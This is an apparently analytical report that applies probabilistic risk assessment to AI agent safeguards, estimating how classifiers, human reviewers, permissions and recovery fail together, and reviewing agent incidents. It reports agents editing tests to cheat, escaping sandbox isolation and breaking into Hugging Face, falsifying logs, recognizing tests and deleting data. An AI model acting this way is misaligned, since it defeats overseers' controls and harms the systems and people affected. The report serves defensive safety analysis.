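If the two barriers were independent, both would have missed about 100 commands (116 × 910 / 1,053), but both missed 110. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. A gap that large would appear less than 1 time in 100 if the misses were independent.

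The 5.2% is based on only six commands, so its 95% range runs from about 2% to 11%. Anthropic's article also doesn't give the number of different commands in the test. If there were only a few, one or two that were hard to recognize could explain much of the overlap.

If the barriers were independent, the testers' overall catch rate implies that they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6, less than half the expected number. Yet the number of dangerous commands that got past both barriers was only 10% higher than expected, at 110 instead of about 100.

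Dependence made little difference to the total because the testers were a weak barrier. They approved 86.4% of dangerous commands overall, so even if they had approved every command the classifier allowed, the total would have risen only from 100 to 116. In general, dependence can multiply the joint miss rate by at most 1 divided by the larger of the two separate miss rates. That limit is 1.16 here, but 100 for two barriers that each miss 1%.

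Yang and Park's formula gives a degree of dependence (d) of 62% for these counts. That is above THERP's level for high dependence, but the sample is small and d could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If two barriers each missed 1% and had a d of 62%, both would miss about 1 time in 160, whereas multiplying their miss rates would give 1 in 10,000.

The error from assuming independence could grow if a company improves its human review. It is 10% for people who approve nearly everything, but it could reach a factor of 60 for reviewers who caught 99% of dangerous commands, if they shared the classifier's weaknesses to the same degree. They might not, because someone who investigates a command could notice things that a tired tester wouldn't.

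In the worked example of agents that might delete a company's data, using the measured overlap gives 0.21 severe losses a year, while multiplying the two separate miss rates gives 0.19. The miss rates are measured, but the 20 attempts a year and the 10% chance of failed recovery are still illustrative.

### When one model checks another

Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI model would avoid fatigue, but the two models may share weaknesses. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running systems in which language models rewrote instructions for other models and judged the results. All the models came from one family. When judging code, they gave too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs.

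A shared bias like this produces correlated errors. Two models that both favor tidy code are likely to approve the same tidy but destructive script, so the second approval adds little evidence that the script is safe. Choosing a model from another family may help, but Wahi notes that other researchers have found similar biases in language models used as judges. Wahi's report doesn't measure how often two models miss the same fault, so it doesn't provide a value for β.

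Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that if one language model runs several safety layers, a single misleading prompt or model error may defeat all of them. Using different models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer examines the same plan. They infer this from how the systems work and don't measure the correlation between the layers' failures.

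They also conclude that assuming independence makes their estimates too pessimistic, which seems to contradict the usual warning. Their design requires every layer to work. If two layers each fail 1% of the time, at least one fails in 1.99% of cases when they are independent, but in only 1% when they always fail together. With backups, harm occurs only if both fail, so correlation makes them less safe.

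Agents often attempt a harmful action because they wrongly judged it to be permitted. A guardrail built on a model from the same family may make the same mistake, and it will then miss a larger share of the agent's own attempts than of the attacks testers wrote. Claude Code hides the agent's explanations from its classifier, but this gives only partial protection, because the agent and the classifier still read the same user request and can misunderstand it in the same way.

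### Other shared causes

An agent's barriers can also fail together because of how a company sets up its systems. If the agent's password also lets it change the guardrail's settings, misuse of that password can defeat both the guardrail and the permissions. Barriers can also fail together when they rely on the same misleading information. In one of Wahi's systems, an incorrect reference answer led the model to delete correct compliance rules so that its results would match. Any check that used the same reference answer would have counted the deletion as an improvement.

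Similarly, a company that stores its backups beside the original data, under the same account, may lose both to one command. Analysts can model this dependency directly instead of including it in a β. Ma and colleagues recommend the same approach for digital controls in reactors, where the failure of one controller can disable several systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that the command that deletes the data also deletes the backups in 20% of cases, and that recovery fails in 10% of the remaining cases. Recovery then fails in 28% of all cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and severe losses in the worked example rise from 0.17 to 0.48 a year. Perfect recovery software would lower that only to 0.34. Moving the backups to an account that the agent can't reach would bring it back to 0.17.

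### How to deal with dependence

The most direct remedy is to test the second barrier on cases that the first one missed. Most of Anthropic's testers saw commands that the classifier had blocked, so their answers don't show how often people catch the commands it misses. Showing each of the 116 missed commands to nine people would take 1,044 testers, about as many as the study used, and would give nine times as many relevant answers. Each tester should still see only one dangerous command among ordinary ones, because seeing many would put them on guard.

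Collecting enough misses takes many test actions when the first barrier is very good. If a guardrail misses 1% of dangerous actions, researchers must test it on about 10,000 dangerous actions to collect 100 misses. They also need a realistic mix of actions, because the misses from a set of artificial attacks may differ from those that occur in ordinary work.

Companies can also reduce dependence by choosing barriers of different kinds. In Wahi, a language model's approval can't override a mechanical check's rejection. In an earlier prototype, a model that was supposed to improve a judge's scoring instructions replaced them with a meaningless placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. This happened to lower the measured error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken instructions. A simple mechanical check that rejected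 any response without ratings would have prevented this.

A person and an AI classifier are very different kinds of barrier, but they still missed some of the same cases. Giving barriers different information may therefore matter more than making them different in kind. For example, Wu and colleagues' guardrail receives a report of the command's effects, which a person reading the prompt doesn't see. A read-only account prevents changes whether or not anyone recognizes the danger.

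When analysts can't measure the overlap, they can report a range instead of a single product. In the worked example, multiplying gives 0.17 severe losses a year. An analyst who knows only the separate failure rates can say only that the true figure is between 0 and 2 a year. The upper limit is 2 because the lowest failure rate is 10%, so all three barriers can fail together in at most 10% of the 20 attempts.

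If tests then showed that the reviewers miss 95% of what the guardrail misses, the company would expect 1.9 deletions a year. Severe losses could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.9 a year, because nobody has tested whether recovery fails in the same cases. The company would learn more by checking whether the agent can delete the backups than by running another test of its reviewers.

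## What changes when the agent can try again or adapt?

An agent, unlike a pipe with a closed valve, may respond to a block by trying another route. An event tree that gives each barrier one chance to stop each attempt therefore leaves out part of the risk. For a persistent agent, the analyst needs the probability that at least one of its attempts gets through.

### How much retries add

Suppose a guardrail stops 90% of attempts and judges each try independently. It stops n tries in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, so:

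P(at least one gets through) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that at least one try gets through is 27% for three tries and 65% for ten. In the worked example of agents that might delete a company's data, the agents gave up after one block, and the company expected 0.17 severe losses a year. If each agent made up to three tries and nothing else changed, the company should expect 0.46 severe losses a year, or 1.11 with up to ten tries.

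Real tries are rarely independent. If the guardrail always allows or always blocks a given command, repeating the command leaves the probability at 10%. If there are ten routes to the same result and the guardrail fails to block exactly one, an agent that tries all ten will always get through. The probability of getting through in ten tries could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

An agent's choices across repeated attempts can be far from independent. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification, and an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. Averaged over the models, agents cheated in 33% of runs when they could submit one solution, and in 38% when they could submit several times and got feedback on each failure. The standard setup allowed ten submissions. If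 each had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, agents would have cheated in 98% of runs. Most of the cheating evidently depended on the model and the task, and extra tries added only a little. However, the experiment measured what agents chose to do, and a guardrail's misses may follow a different pattern.

### Limits on repeated denials

Coding tools now limit how many times an agent can be blocked before they interrupt it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an automatic reviewer interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's documentation. In Claude Code, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to the guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*.

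If a guardrail stops 90% of independent tries, an agent limited to three tries has a 27% chance of getting through. That chance rises to 65% with ten tries and 88% with 20. The limit of three provides most of the protection, and the looser limits cover denials scattered through a long session.

When Codex's reviewer denies an action, it gives the agent its reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Stopping at the first denial would be even safer, but it would also end a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI reports that in its own use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases.

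A limit of three blocks in a row rarely interrupts ordinary work. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. If false alarms were independent, all three actions in a set of three would be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million sets. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, where auto mode wrongly blocked 32% of the safe actions it checked, the same calculation gives about one in 30.

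When auto mode reaches the limit and pauses, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The paid testers in Anthropic's study approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If the agent makes a fourth try and the user approves it at that rate, the chance that one of the four tries gets through is 0.271 + 0.729 × 0.864, or 90%. A user might well check more carefully after three blocks than the testers did at a routine prompt. If not, ending the session would be much safer than asking the user to approve the action.

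### Competing ways for a run to end

A limit on tries is only one way for a run to end. Bouke combines the others in a "competing-hazards" model, which borrows its mathematics from the study of survival times. The model divides a run into numbered tries, harmless ones included, up to a budget of K. Each try has one of four results:

1. **Authorized completion (s):** the agent finishes the task within its permissions.
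2. **Safe stopping (g):** the agent reports that it can't do the task, or hands it to a person, and takes no further action.
3. **Out-of-scope effect (e):** an action has an effect that the operator did not authorize.
4. **Continuation:** none of these happens, and the agent tries again. A blocked attempt belongs here.

The first three end the run, so they compete with one another. An agent that has finished or stopped can no longer do harm in that run. The letters stand for hazards, meaning the probability of each ending at a given try if the run has lasted that long. The hazard of an out-of-scope effect at try t has two factors:

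eₜ = aₜ × bₜ

Here a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope, and b is the probability that the environment, including its barriers, lets the attempt take effect. Both depend on what has happened in the run, so an earlier blocked attempt can raise or lower either one. If a monitor can also end the run, it adds a fourth hazard, d.

Adding the hazards at one try gives h, the total probability that the run ends there. The probability of an out-of-scope effect within K tries is then:

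F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 − h₁) + e₃(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + … + e_K(1 − h₁) … (1 − h_K₋₁)

Each term is the probability that the run survives to a given try and then ends in an out-of-scope effect. If the hazards stay the same throughout, the sum simplifies to:

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

The retry arithmetic is the special case in which the agent attempts the forbidden action every time and never finishes or stops. Then e and h are both 0.1, and the chance that the action succeeds within ten tries is 65%.

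Bouke works through two cases with ten tries and no safe stopping. In both, completion and an out-of-scope effect are equally likely at each try:

| Hazard of each ending, per try | Still running after ten tries | Out-of-scope effect within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98¹⁰ = 82% | 0.5 × 0.183 = 0.0915 (0.092 in the paper) |
| 0.10 | 0.80¹⁰ = 11% | 0.5 × 0.893 = 0.446 |

With unlimited tries, half the runs would end in an out-of-scope effect in both cases. The first figure is lower only because most of those runs have not finished. A benchmark result of 9% at ten tries could therefore come from a fairly safe agent or from a slow one that the researchers stopped early.

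Leaving out the safe endings can make a violation look inevitable. Dhodapkar and Pishori modeled simulated office and technical tasks with a violation as the only permanent state, and concluded that every agent would eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. That follows from the design of the model, which has no way for an agent to finish its job. Only 4% of their system administration runs ended in a violation. Their figures for a fixed number of steps are more useful. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with less than 5% from any risk level in technical tasks.

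For N agents working separately, Bouke gives the probability that at least one has an out-of-scope effect:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − F(K))ᴺ

Ten agents, each with the 9% risk in the first case, have a combined risk of 62%. This assumes that their runs are independent, that they share no findings, and that the end of one agent's run does not stop the others. Agents built on the same model or given the same impossible task may fail together, as barriers do when they share a cause of failure. If the runs are not independent, the combined risk could range from 9%, if all ten always fail together, to 91%, if no two ever do.

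A single agent with 100 tries would have a risk of only 43%, because its run ends once it completes the task, whereas the ten separate agents continue after one succeeds. If agents share findings, each may benefit from the others' tries, but sharing could also help them finish sooner or recognize that they should stop. Bouke therefore treats the idea that sharing works like a larger budget as a hypothesis to test.

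### Why the tree needs a way to stop

When a task can't be completed within the agent's permissions, s is zero. If the agent has unlimited tries and no monitor ends the run, the probability of an out-of-scope effect is then e / (e + g). If the agent also has no way to stop safely, g is zero and that probability is 1.

In the earlier example of agents that might delete a company's data, the guardrail lets 10% of tries through, so e is 0.1. If an agent stops and asks for help after half of its blocked tries, the hazard of safe stopping is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, for each try. Over ten tries, the chance of getting past the guardrail falls from 65% to 18%, and severe losses fall from 1.11 to 0.31 a year. Allowing more tries would barely change these figures, because hardly any runs last that long.

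Bouke also gives a formula for the largest budget that keeps the risk within a chosen tolerance, ε:

K_max = ln(1 − εh / e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If the company accepts a 20% chance that an agent eventually gets past the guardrail, it has to set a limit of two tries for agents that never give up. Agents that give up half the time when blocked need no limit, because their long-run risk is below 20%. Both results assume that the chances of getting past the guardrail and of giving up stay the same on every try. An agent that knows how many tries it has left might behave differently near the end, and 90 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke reviewed don't state whether the agent knew its budget.

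*ImpossibleBench* provides the best-known evidence that giving agents a way to stop can matter this much. On one set of 349 altered tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. When Zhong and colleagues gave the agents a phrase they could submit to flag a task for a human and end the run immediately, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Adding it reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks relatively little.

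The instructions had already required the agents to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. But the software kept returning failed submissions for another try, so the agents had no recognized way to stop. A written instruction to stop is much weaker if the system doesn't act on it. In one incident in Bouke's audit, an agent's command to abort failed because of a misconfiguration.

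The fall from 54% to 9% doesn't show how the option worked. The agent may have flagged tasks on which it would otherwise have cheated, which would be a rise in g. Or being offered the option may have made it less inclined to cheat even when it didn't use it, which would be a fall in a. Bouke notes that Zhong and colleagues did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so their totals fit both explanations.

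The second explanation is plausible because wording alone had a large effect elsewhere in the study. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on a set of simpler programming problems. Which explanation is right matters to a company that plans to copy the idea. If agents flag many tasks, someone has to respond, and a reviewer who simply tells the agent to carry on may undo the benefit.

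Hiding the tests also brought cheating close to zero, but for a clearer reason. The agents could no longer see what they had to match, which reduced b. Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the original tasks. Read-only access preserved their performance and stopped them from changing the tests, although some found other ways to cheat.

Few evaluations could separate these effects. Of the 102 that Bouke reviewed, only 20 record both safe stopping and violations as separate outcomes, and 79 don't distinguish an agent that ran out of tries from one that failed.

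### The dispute over intelligent adversaries

Terrorism analysts have long argued about a harder case, in which an opponent studies the defenses before choosing where to strike. The US Department of Homeland Security has used a formula much like the one for an agent:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability), and the harm if it does (consequence). Suppose an attack would succeed 10% of the time at one site and 90% at another. An attacker who chooses at random succeeds 50% of the time on average, but one who knows which site is weaker can succeed 90% of the time. Cox proposed working out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then choosing the defense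 that leaves the attacker with the least to gain.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the formula as a way to think about risk but rejected it as a way to calculate the risk of terrorism. According to the review, analysts can in principle handle dependence between the factors by making each probability conditional on the others and multiplying as before, but feedback is harder to handle because a choice that changes one factor also changes the rest. The review found the department's methods for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes close to the state of the art, because they drew on extensive data and analysts had checked them against real events. It found none of the department's other methods adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability.

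Norman Rasmussen, who led the *Reactor Safety Study*, had seen this problem by 1976. The review quotes his warning that the study treated failures as random, and that this assumption was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the method in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). They argued that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, in terrorism as in engineering, and that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of risk.

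Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker acts on different information from the analyst. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. A conventional analysis predicts B, so the whole defense budget is spent against B. This would cut the deaths from a successful B by 900,000, while splitting the budget would cut the deaths from either attack by 800,000.

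Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker switches to A. Defending only B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). Splitting the budget saves 576,000, because it also helps in the cases where the attacker switches to A and succeeds (0.4 × 0.3). The original success probabilities were correct, but the analyst wrongly assumed the attacker would learn nothing new.

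Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong, because an attacker may read the analysis and avoid whatever it ranks as most likely.

In a letter responding to these criticisms, Ezell argued that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the general claim, but Ezell's point about scale still has some merit, since a small example with known options is much easier to solve than the problem of defending a real country. The National Research Council's distinction is the most useful part of the dispute for an analyst of AI agents, because agents differ in how much feedback they create.

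### Which agents act like adversaries?

An agent that is merely persistent reacts to blocks within a run, which Bouke's hazards already allow for. It doesn't study the company's risk assessment or wait for the day when the company's defenses are weakest. Researchers can also repeat the run thousands of times, which nobody can do with a terrorist group. Tests can therefore address the objection for this kind of agent, provided they cover whole runs with the barriers in place and retries allowed.

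The rule matters most when a company adds a barrier. Suppose 16 of 20 attempts a year use one route and 4 use another, and the company closes the first route. A fixed tree predicts an 80% reduction in attempts. If half of the blocked agents switch to the second route, 12 attempts remain, and the reduction is only 40%.

Records of past attacks can mislead defenders about which route works better for attackers. In a hypothetical record from Brown and Cox, 46% of type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of type B. But B worked better for both elite attackers (91% versus 50%) and ordinary ones (10% versus 5%). A looked easier only because elite attackers had nearly always chosen it. A company that pools logs from strong and weak models could likewise close the wrong route first.

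The objection applies almost fully when an attacker steers the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. The attacker can study the product, choose among targets and wait. Trajectory Labs measured success rates for one set of hidden-instruction attacks, and a determined attacker could do better. The frequency of attacks will also depend partly on how well they work.

An analyst can still use the tree for this case by assuming the worst about the branches an attacker can influence. In the worked example, suppose the agent always attempts the deletion and both the guardrail and the reviewers miss it. The chance of a severe loss is then 10% per attack, which is the chance that recovery fails. Removing the agent's permission to delete the data reduces the chance of a severe loss to zero. The company can compare relying on recovery with removing the permission without guessing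 how many attacks to expect, although it would need that number to estimate yearly losses.

An agent that behaves differently when it recognizes a test creates a problem even if nobody is attacking. The measured propensity is then an average over tests it recognized and tests it didn't, and real use may resemble only the second group. If m is the share of all tests with an attempt and u is the share of tests that the agent didn't recognize, then:

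P(attempt | test not recognized) ≤ m / u

Suppose an agent attempts the harmful action in 2% of tests. If it fails to recognize 40% of them as tests, it could be attempting the action in up to 5% of those unrecognized tests. If it fails to recognize only 5%, the limit is 40%. Running more tests of the same kind makes the 2% estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias caused by the agent recognizing tests. Researchers also have to infer what the agent recognized from its behavior or written reasoning, so the share of unrecognized tests is uncertain too.

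The bias can go in either direction. Bouke's audit includes a Gemini model and an Anthropic research model that stopped their intrusions after realizing that the targets were real. For agents like these, a test that looks artificial could overstate how likely they are to attack real systems.

More realistic tests, such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations, should reduce the difference between the two groups. The company can also rely more on barriers that work whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test, such as a read-only account that prevents deletions. The company can test recovery without the agent, by deleting a copy of the data and trying to restore it.

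## What do recorded agent incidents show about which barriers fail?

Incident reports show what failed when agents exceeded their limits in practice, although nearly all published incidents happened during testing or training. Bouke audited 22 incidents, alongside the 102 evaluations discussed earlier. An incident qualified if an agent using tools had, or tried to have, an effect outside the limits its operator had set. It also needed a primary source, such as a report by the developer, an outside tester or a regulator. The search covered January 2025 to September 26, 2026.

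| Question | Answers for the 22 incidents |
|---|---|
| Where did it happen? | 12 in evaluations, 6 in internal tests, 3 in training or evaluation systems that reached public services, 1 in deployment |
| Did it have an effect outside the permitted scope? | 20 yes, 2 no |
| Did the agent have open network access? | 19 yes, 3 no |
| Did the agent stop? | 13 continued, 5 reports don't say, 4 other |
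| Could the agent have completed its task within its permissions? | 6 no, 9 unknown, 7 other |

The environment barrier failed most often. In 19 incidents, agents reached the internet or other outside systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. Eight of those also involved exposed or shared passwords or access keys. The two incidents without an outside effect were experiments designed to contain whatever the agent did.

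Three of the four "other" answers on stopping come from cases mentioned earlier. Two agents stopped after realizing that their targets were real, and a third tried to give up seven more times after its command to abort failed. In the fourth case, a contained experiment, an agent appealed to regulators and the media without permission.

Some of these answers depend on who coded the reports. A second coder, who worked from the same sources without seeing the first coder's answers, gave the same answer about coordination between agents in 86% of incidents, about stopping in 77%, and about whether the task was feasible in 55%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores are 0.74, 0.62 and 0.33. Most disagreements about feasibility arose when one coder inferred an answer and the other chose "unknown", so the count of six impossible tasks is best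 read as a minimum.

The audit provides very little evidence about agents in ordinary use, because developers often switch off a product's safeguards during testing, and a business whose agent deletes its files may never publish a report.

### Two incidents, branch by branch

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left one another messages in a shared store of software packages and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, where, according to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories.

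METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, investigated the agents' behavior with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They recognized that the attack was outside their task.

The only deployment incident in Bouke's audit is the deletion of a production database by a coding agent in July 2025. The table shows both incidents on the tree, with the deletion as Bouke recorded it:

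| Branch | Hugging Face intrusion | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Agents in a hacking test could reach a shared software store | The agent had access to a live database |
| Attempt | About 700 agents joined the attack | The agent took a prohibited route and did not stop |
| Guardrail | Switched off for the test | Not recorded |
| Human review | Staff investigated earlier warnings but let testing continue | Not recorded |
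| Environment | Network isolation failed | Permissions allowed the deletion |
| Recovery | Hugging Face cut off access, but nobody could recall the copied data | Not recorded |

A guardrail that is switched off has a failure probability of 1, however well it performs in tests. Reactor analysts treat equipment out for maintenance the same way, as Hunter did with the firewater pump at Duane Arnold. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. It later ran its automatic reviewer on a set of the agents' records and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

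The same decision also affected propensity. In a follow-up test, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its products. Running the models without their normal setup therefore raised the number of attempts and also removed a barrier against them. An analyst who changed only the guardrail branch would miss the increase in attempts. Both findings are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards after the fact.

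Nobody approved the agents' actions one at a time, so the nearest thing to human review was the staff's response to warnings. OpenAI lists three:

- **May 26:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** an alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, where agents were using the software store to communicate and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
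- **July 5:** after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the store. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

By July 8, agents had reached the internet by another route. In a fixed event tree, the July 5 repair would have closed the path, but these agents could look for a new one. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) described the episode as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

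A monitor that reads the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on July 19, six days after the attack ended, and was triggered by different activity.

This account of the barriers comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but the agreed scope of its work excluded how well the safeguards worked. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warns that these agents made mistakes.

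Information is missing for half of the branches in the database deletion's event tree. The audit doesn't show whether a guardrail failed or none existed, so it's unclear whether the company needs to improve its guardrail or install one. The clearest lesson is about permissions, since read-only access would have prevented the deletion.

### Impossible tasks and the ratio of 47

OpenAI found 198 tasks in ExploitGym, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke used the figures to compare how often these tasks and the others appeared there.

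Suppose the agents discussed 100 different tasks. Then 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks appeared on the board, or 47%, compared with 7 of the other 700, or 1%. The ratio is:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The number of tasks discussed cancels out, so the ratio would be the same for 50 tasks or 150. Rounding matters a little, since a true share anywhere from 92.5% to 93.5% gives a ratio between 44 and 51.

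The ratio compares tasks, so it does not mean that an agent with a never-solved task was 47 times as likely to attack Hugging Face. Many agents could work on the same task, and an agent could discuss a task without joining the attack. Agents with hard tasks may also have worked for longer, which would have given them more chances to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed.

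Still, a difference this large is good reason for analysts to treat impossible tasks as a separate type of opportunity. It also suggests the simple precaution of removing tasks that no model has solved or giving agents a recognized way to report them. METR notes that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

### Missing denominators

To estimate propensity, analysts divide by the number of opportunities, and to estimate a barrier's miss rate, they divide by the number of attempts that reached it. Incident reports usually cover only the cases at the end of the tree, because people write them after something has happened.

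Suppose agents have 100,000 opportunities in a year, make 1,000 attempts and get 20 past the barriers. The propensity is 1%, and the barriers miss 2% of attempts. If companies report only the 20 successes, the barriers appear to fail every time, because the reports leave out the 980 blocked attempts. They also leave out the 99,000 opportunities that agents declined. The same 20 reports could come from agents that made 40 attempts against barriers that miss half of them. So the 20 effects in Bouke's 22 incidents don't show that barriers fail 91% of the time.

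Even with METR's unusually detailed figures, the estimated propensity to join the attack depends on which agents are counted. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. The 533 agents had already chosen to stay on a forbidden message board, while many of the agents OpenAI launched never found it.

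The agents assigned one another work and shared what they found, so their decisions were not independent. The attack is closer to one event with 700 participants than to 700 separate attempts. Treating the attempts as separate would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

Counting incidents over time has a similar weakness. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three reasons why a count can rise: people report more of the incidents, they use AI more, or each use becomes more dangerous. In symbols:

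reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × share reported

Exposure here means the number of chances for harm to occur, much like opportunities in the tree. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends, because a constant reporting bias distorts a trend less than a total. For agents, the bias has recently been changing. By my count of the dates in Bouke's table, companies disclosed eight of the 22 incidents in September 2026, including one from October 2025. A chart by disclosure date would show a surge that partly reflects a change in what companies chose to publish.

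Evaluations could supply the missing counts, since researchers can record every attempt. But in Bouke's audit of 102 evaluations, 23 distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, and only 11 of those do so fully. None records everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up over repeated attempts.

Bouke proposes that every incident report should cover at least the following:

- whether the agent could have completed its task within its permissions
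- whether it had a way to stop, and whether it tried to use it
- what allowed the action to take effect, such as open network access or an exposed password
- how many agents took part and how they communicated
- when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company disclosed it

These details would help analysts place an incident on the tree, but they wouldn't provide denominators. Bouke proposes getting those from a log with one entry for each attempt, including blocked ones. A company filling in an event tree also needs to count the opportunities the agent declined and record how many attempts reached each barrier.

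The agent must not be able to alter the log, because hidden attempts would make both the agent's propensity and the barriers' miss rates look too low. In about 7% of the records it examined, METR found entries that an agent had falsified to make one command look like another. The cases it found were small tests, but larger falsifications might have been harder to spot.

### Scoring a blocked action

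When a barrier stops an agent, analysts can score the event as a precursor, as the NRC does for reactors. In one such case, which Anthropic describes from its own work, Claude tried during a long session to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs using hundreds of specialized chips. Claude Code's auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

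To score this event, the analyst sets the probability of an attempt to 1, because the attempt happened. The classifier worked, so it keeps its usual failure probability, as Duane Arnold's generators did. That probability was 11% in Anthropic's study with paid testers. In auto mode, no person normally checks an action that the classifier allows, so human review adds no protection.

The analyst must then estimate the chance that recovery fails. Engineers usually save a training job's progress at intervals, so most of the work might survive. The calculation below assumes that recovery fails 10% of the time, which is illustrative, and that Claude had permission to run the commands:

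| Barriers before the commands run | Chance that the commands run (measured in the study) | Chance of severe loss (recovery illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only, as in auto mode | 116 / 1,053 = 11.0% | 1.1%, or 1 in 91 |
| Classifier, then a person | 110 / 1,053 = 10.4% | 1.0%, or 1 in 96 |
| A person only | 910 / 1,053 = 86.4% | 8.6%, or 1 in 12 |

If a similar attempt happened again in auto mode, the chance of a severe loss would be about 1.1%. This estimate doesn't apply to the exact same commands, because a classifier that blocked them once would probably block them again. The 11% miss rate used here may be too high, since an action on this scale may be easier to recognize than the average command in the study. But the classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions taken from Anthropic's everyday work, and that rate would raise the chance to 1.7%. The calculation also assumes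 that Claude makes one attempt and gives up if blocked.

The score is above the NRC's threshold of one in 1,000 for a "significant" precursor, but that threshold applies to core damage, which is far worse than losing some training jobs. Scores are more useful for comparing agent incidents. In another case that Anthropic describes, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. Nobody can reliably undo a leak, so recovery gets a failure probability of 1. Anthropic's test on synthetic data leaks had a 5.7% miss rate, so the score is also 5.7%, five times that of the mass shutdown. Which event matters more also depends on what the report contained.

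Near misses are useful because they are more common than severe losses. Suppose a company records 20 attempts like the mass shutdown in a year. If each has a 1.1% chance of causing a severe loss, the company should expect 0.22 severe losses a year and has an 80% chance of seeing none. From a year without a loss, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 a year. The 20 attempts give a 95% range of about 12 to 31 attempts a year. At 1.1% each, that is 0.13 to 0.34 severe losses a year, with an upper limit almost nine times lower than the one based on losses alone.

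That precision depends on the 1.1% figure. If the classifier missed 81% of these attempts, as it did in Ji and colleagues' stress test, the company should expect 1.6 severe losses a year. Counts of near misses improve estimates for the first part of the tree, but analysts still need to test the later branches separately. Counts of close encounters near Reagan National Airport had the same limitation.

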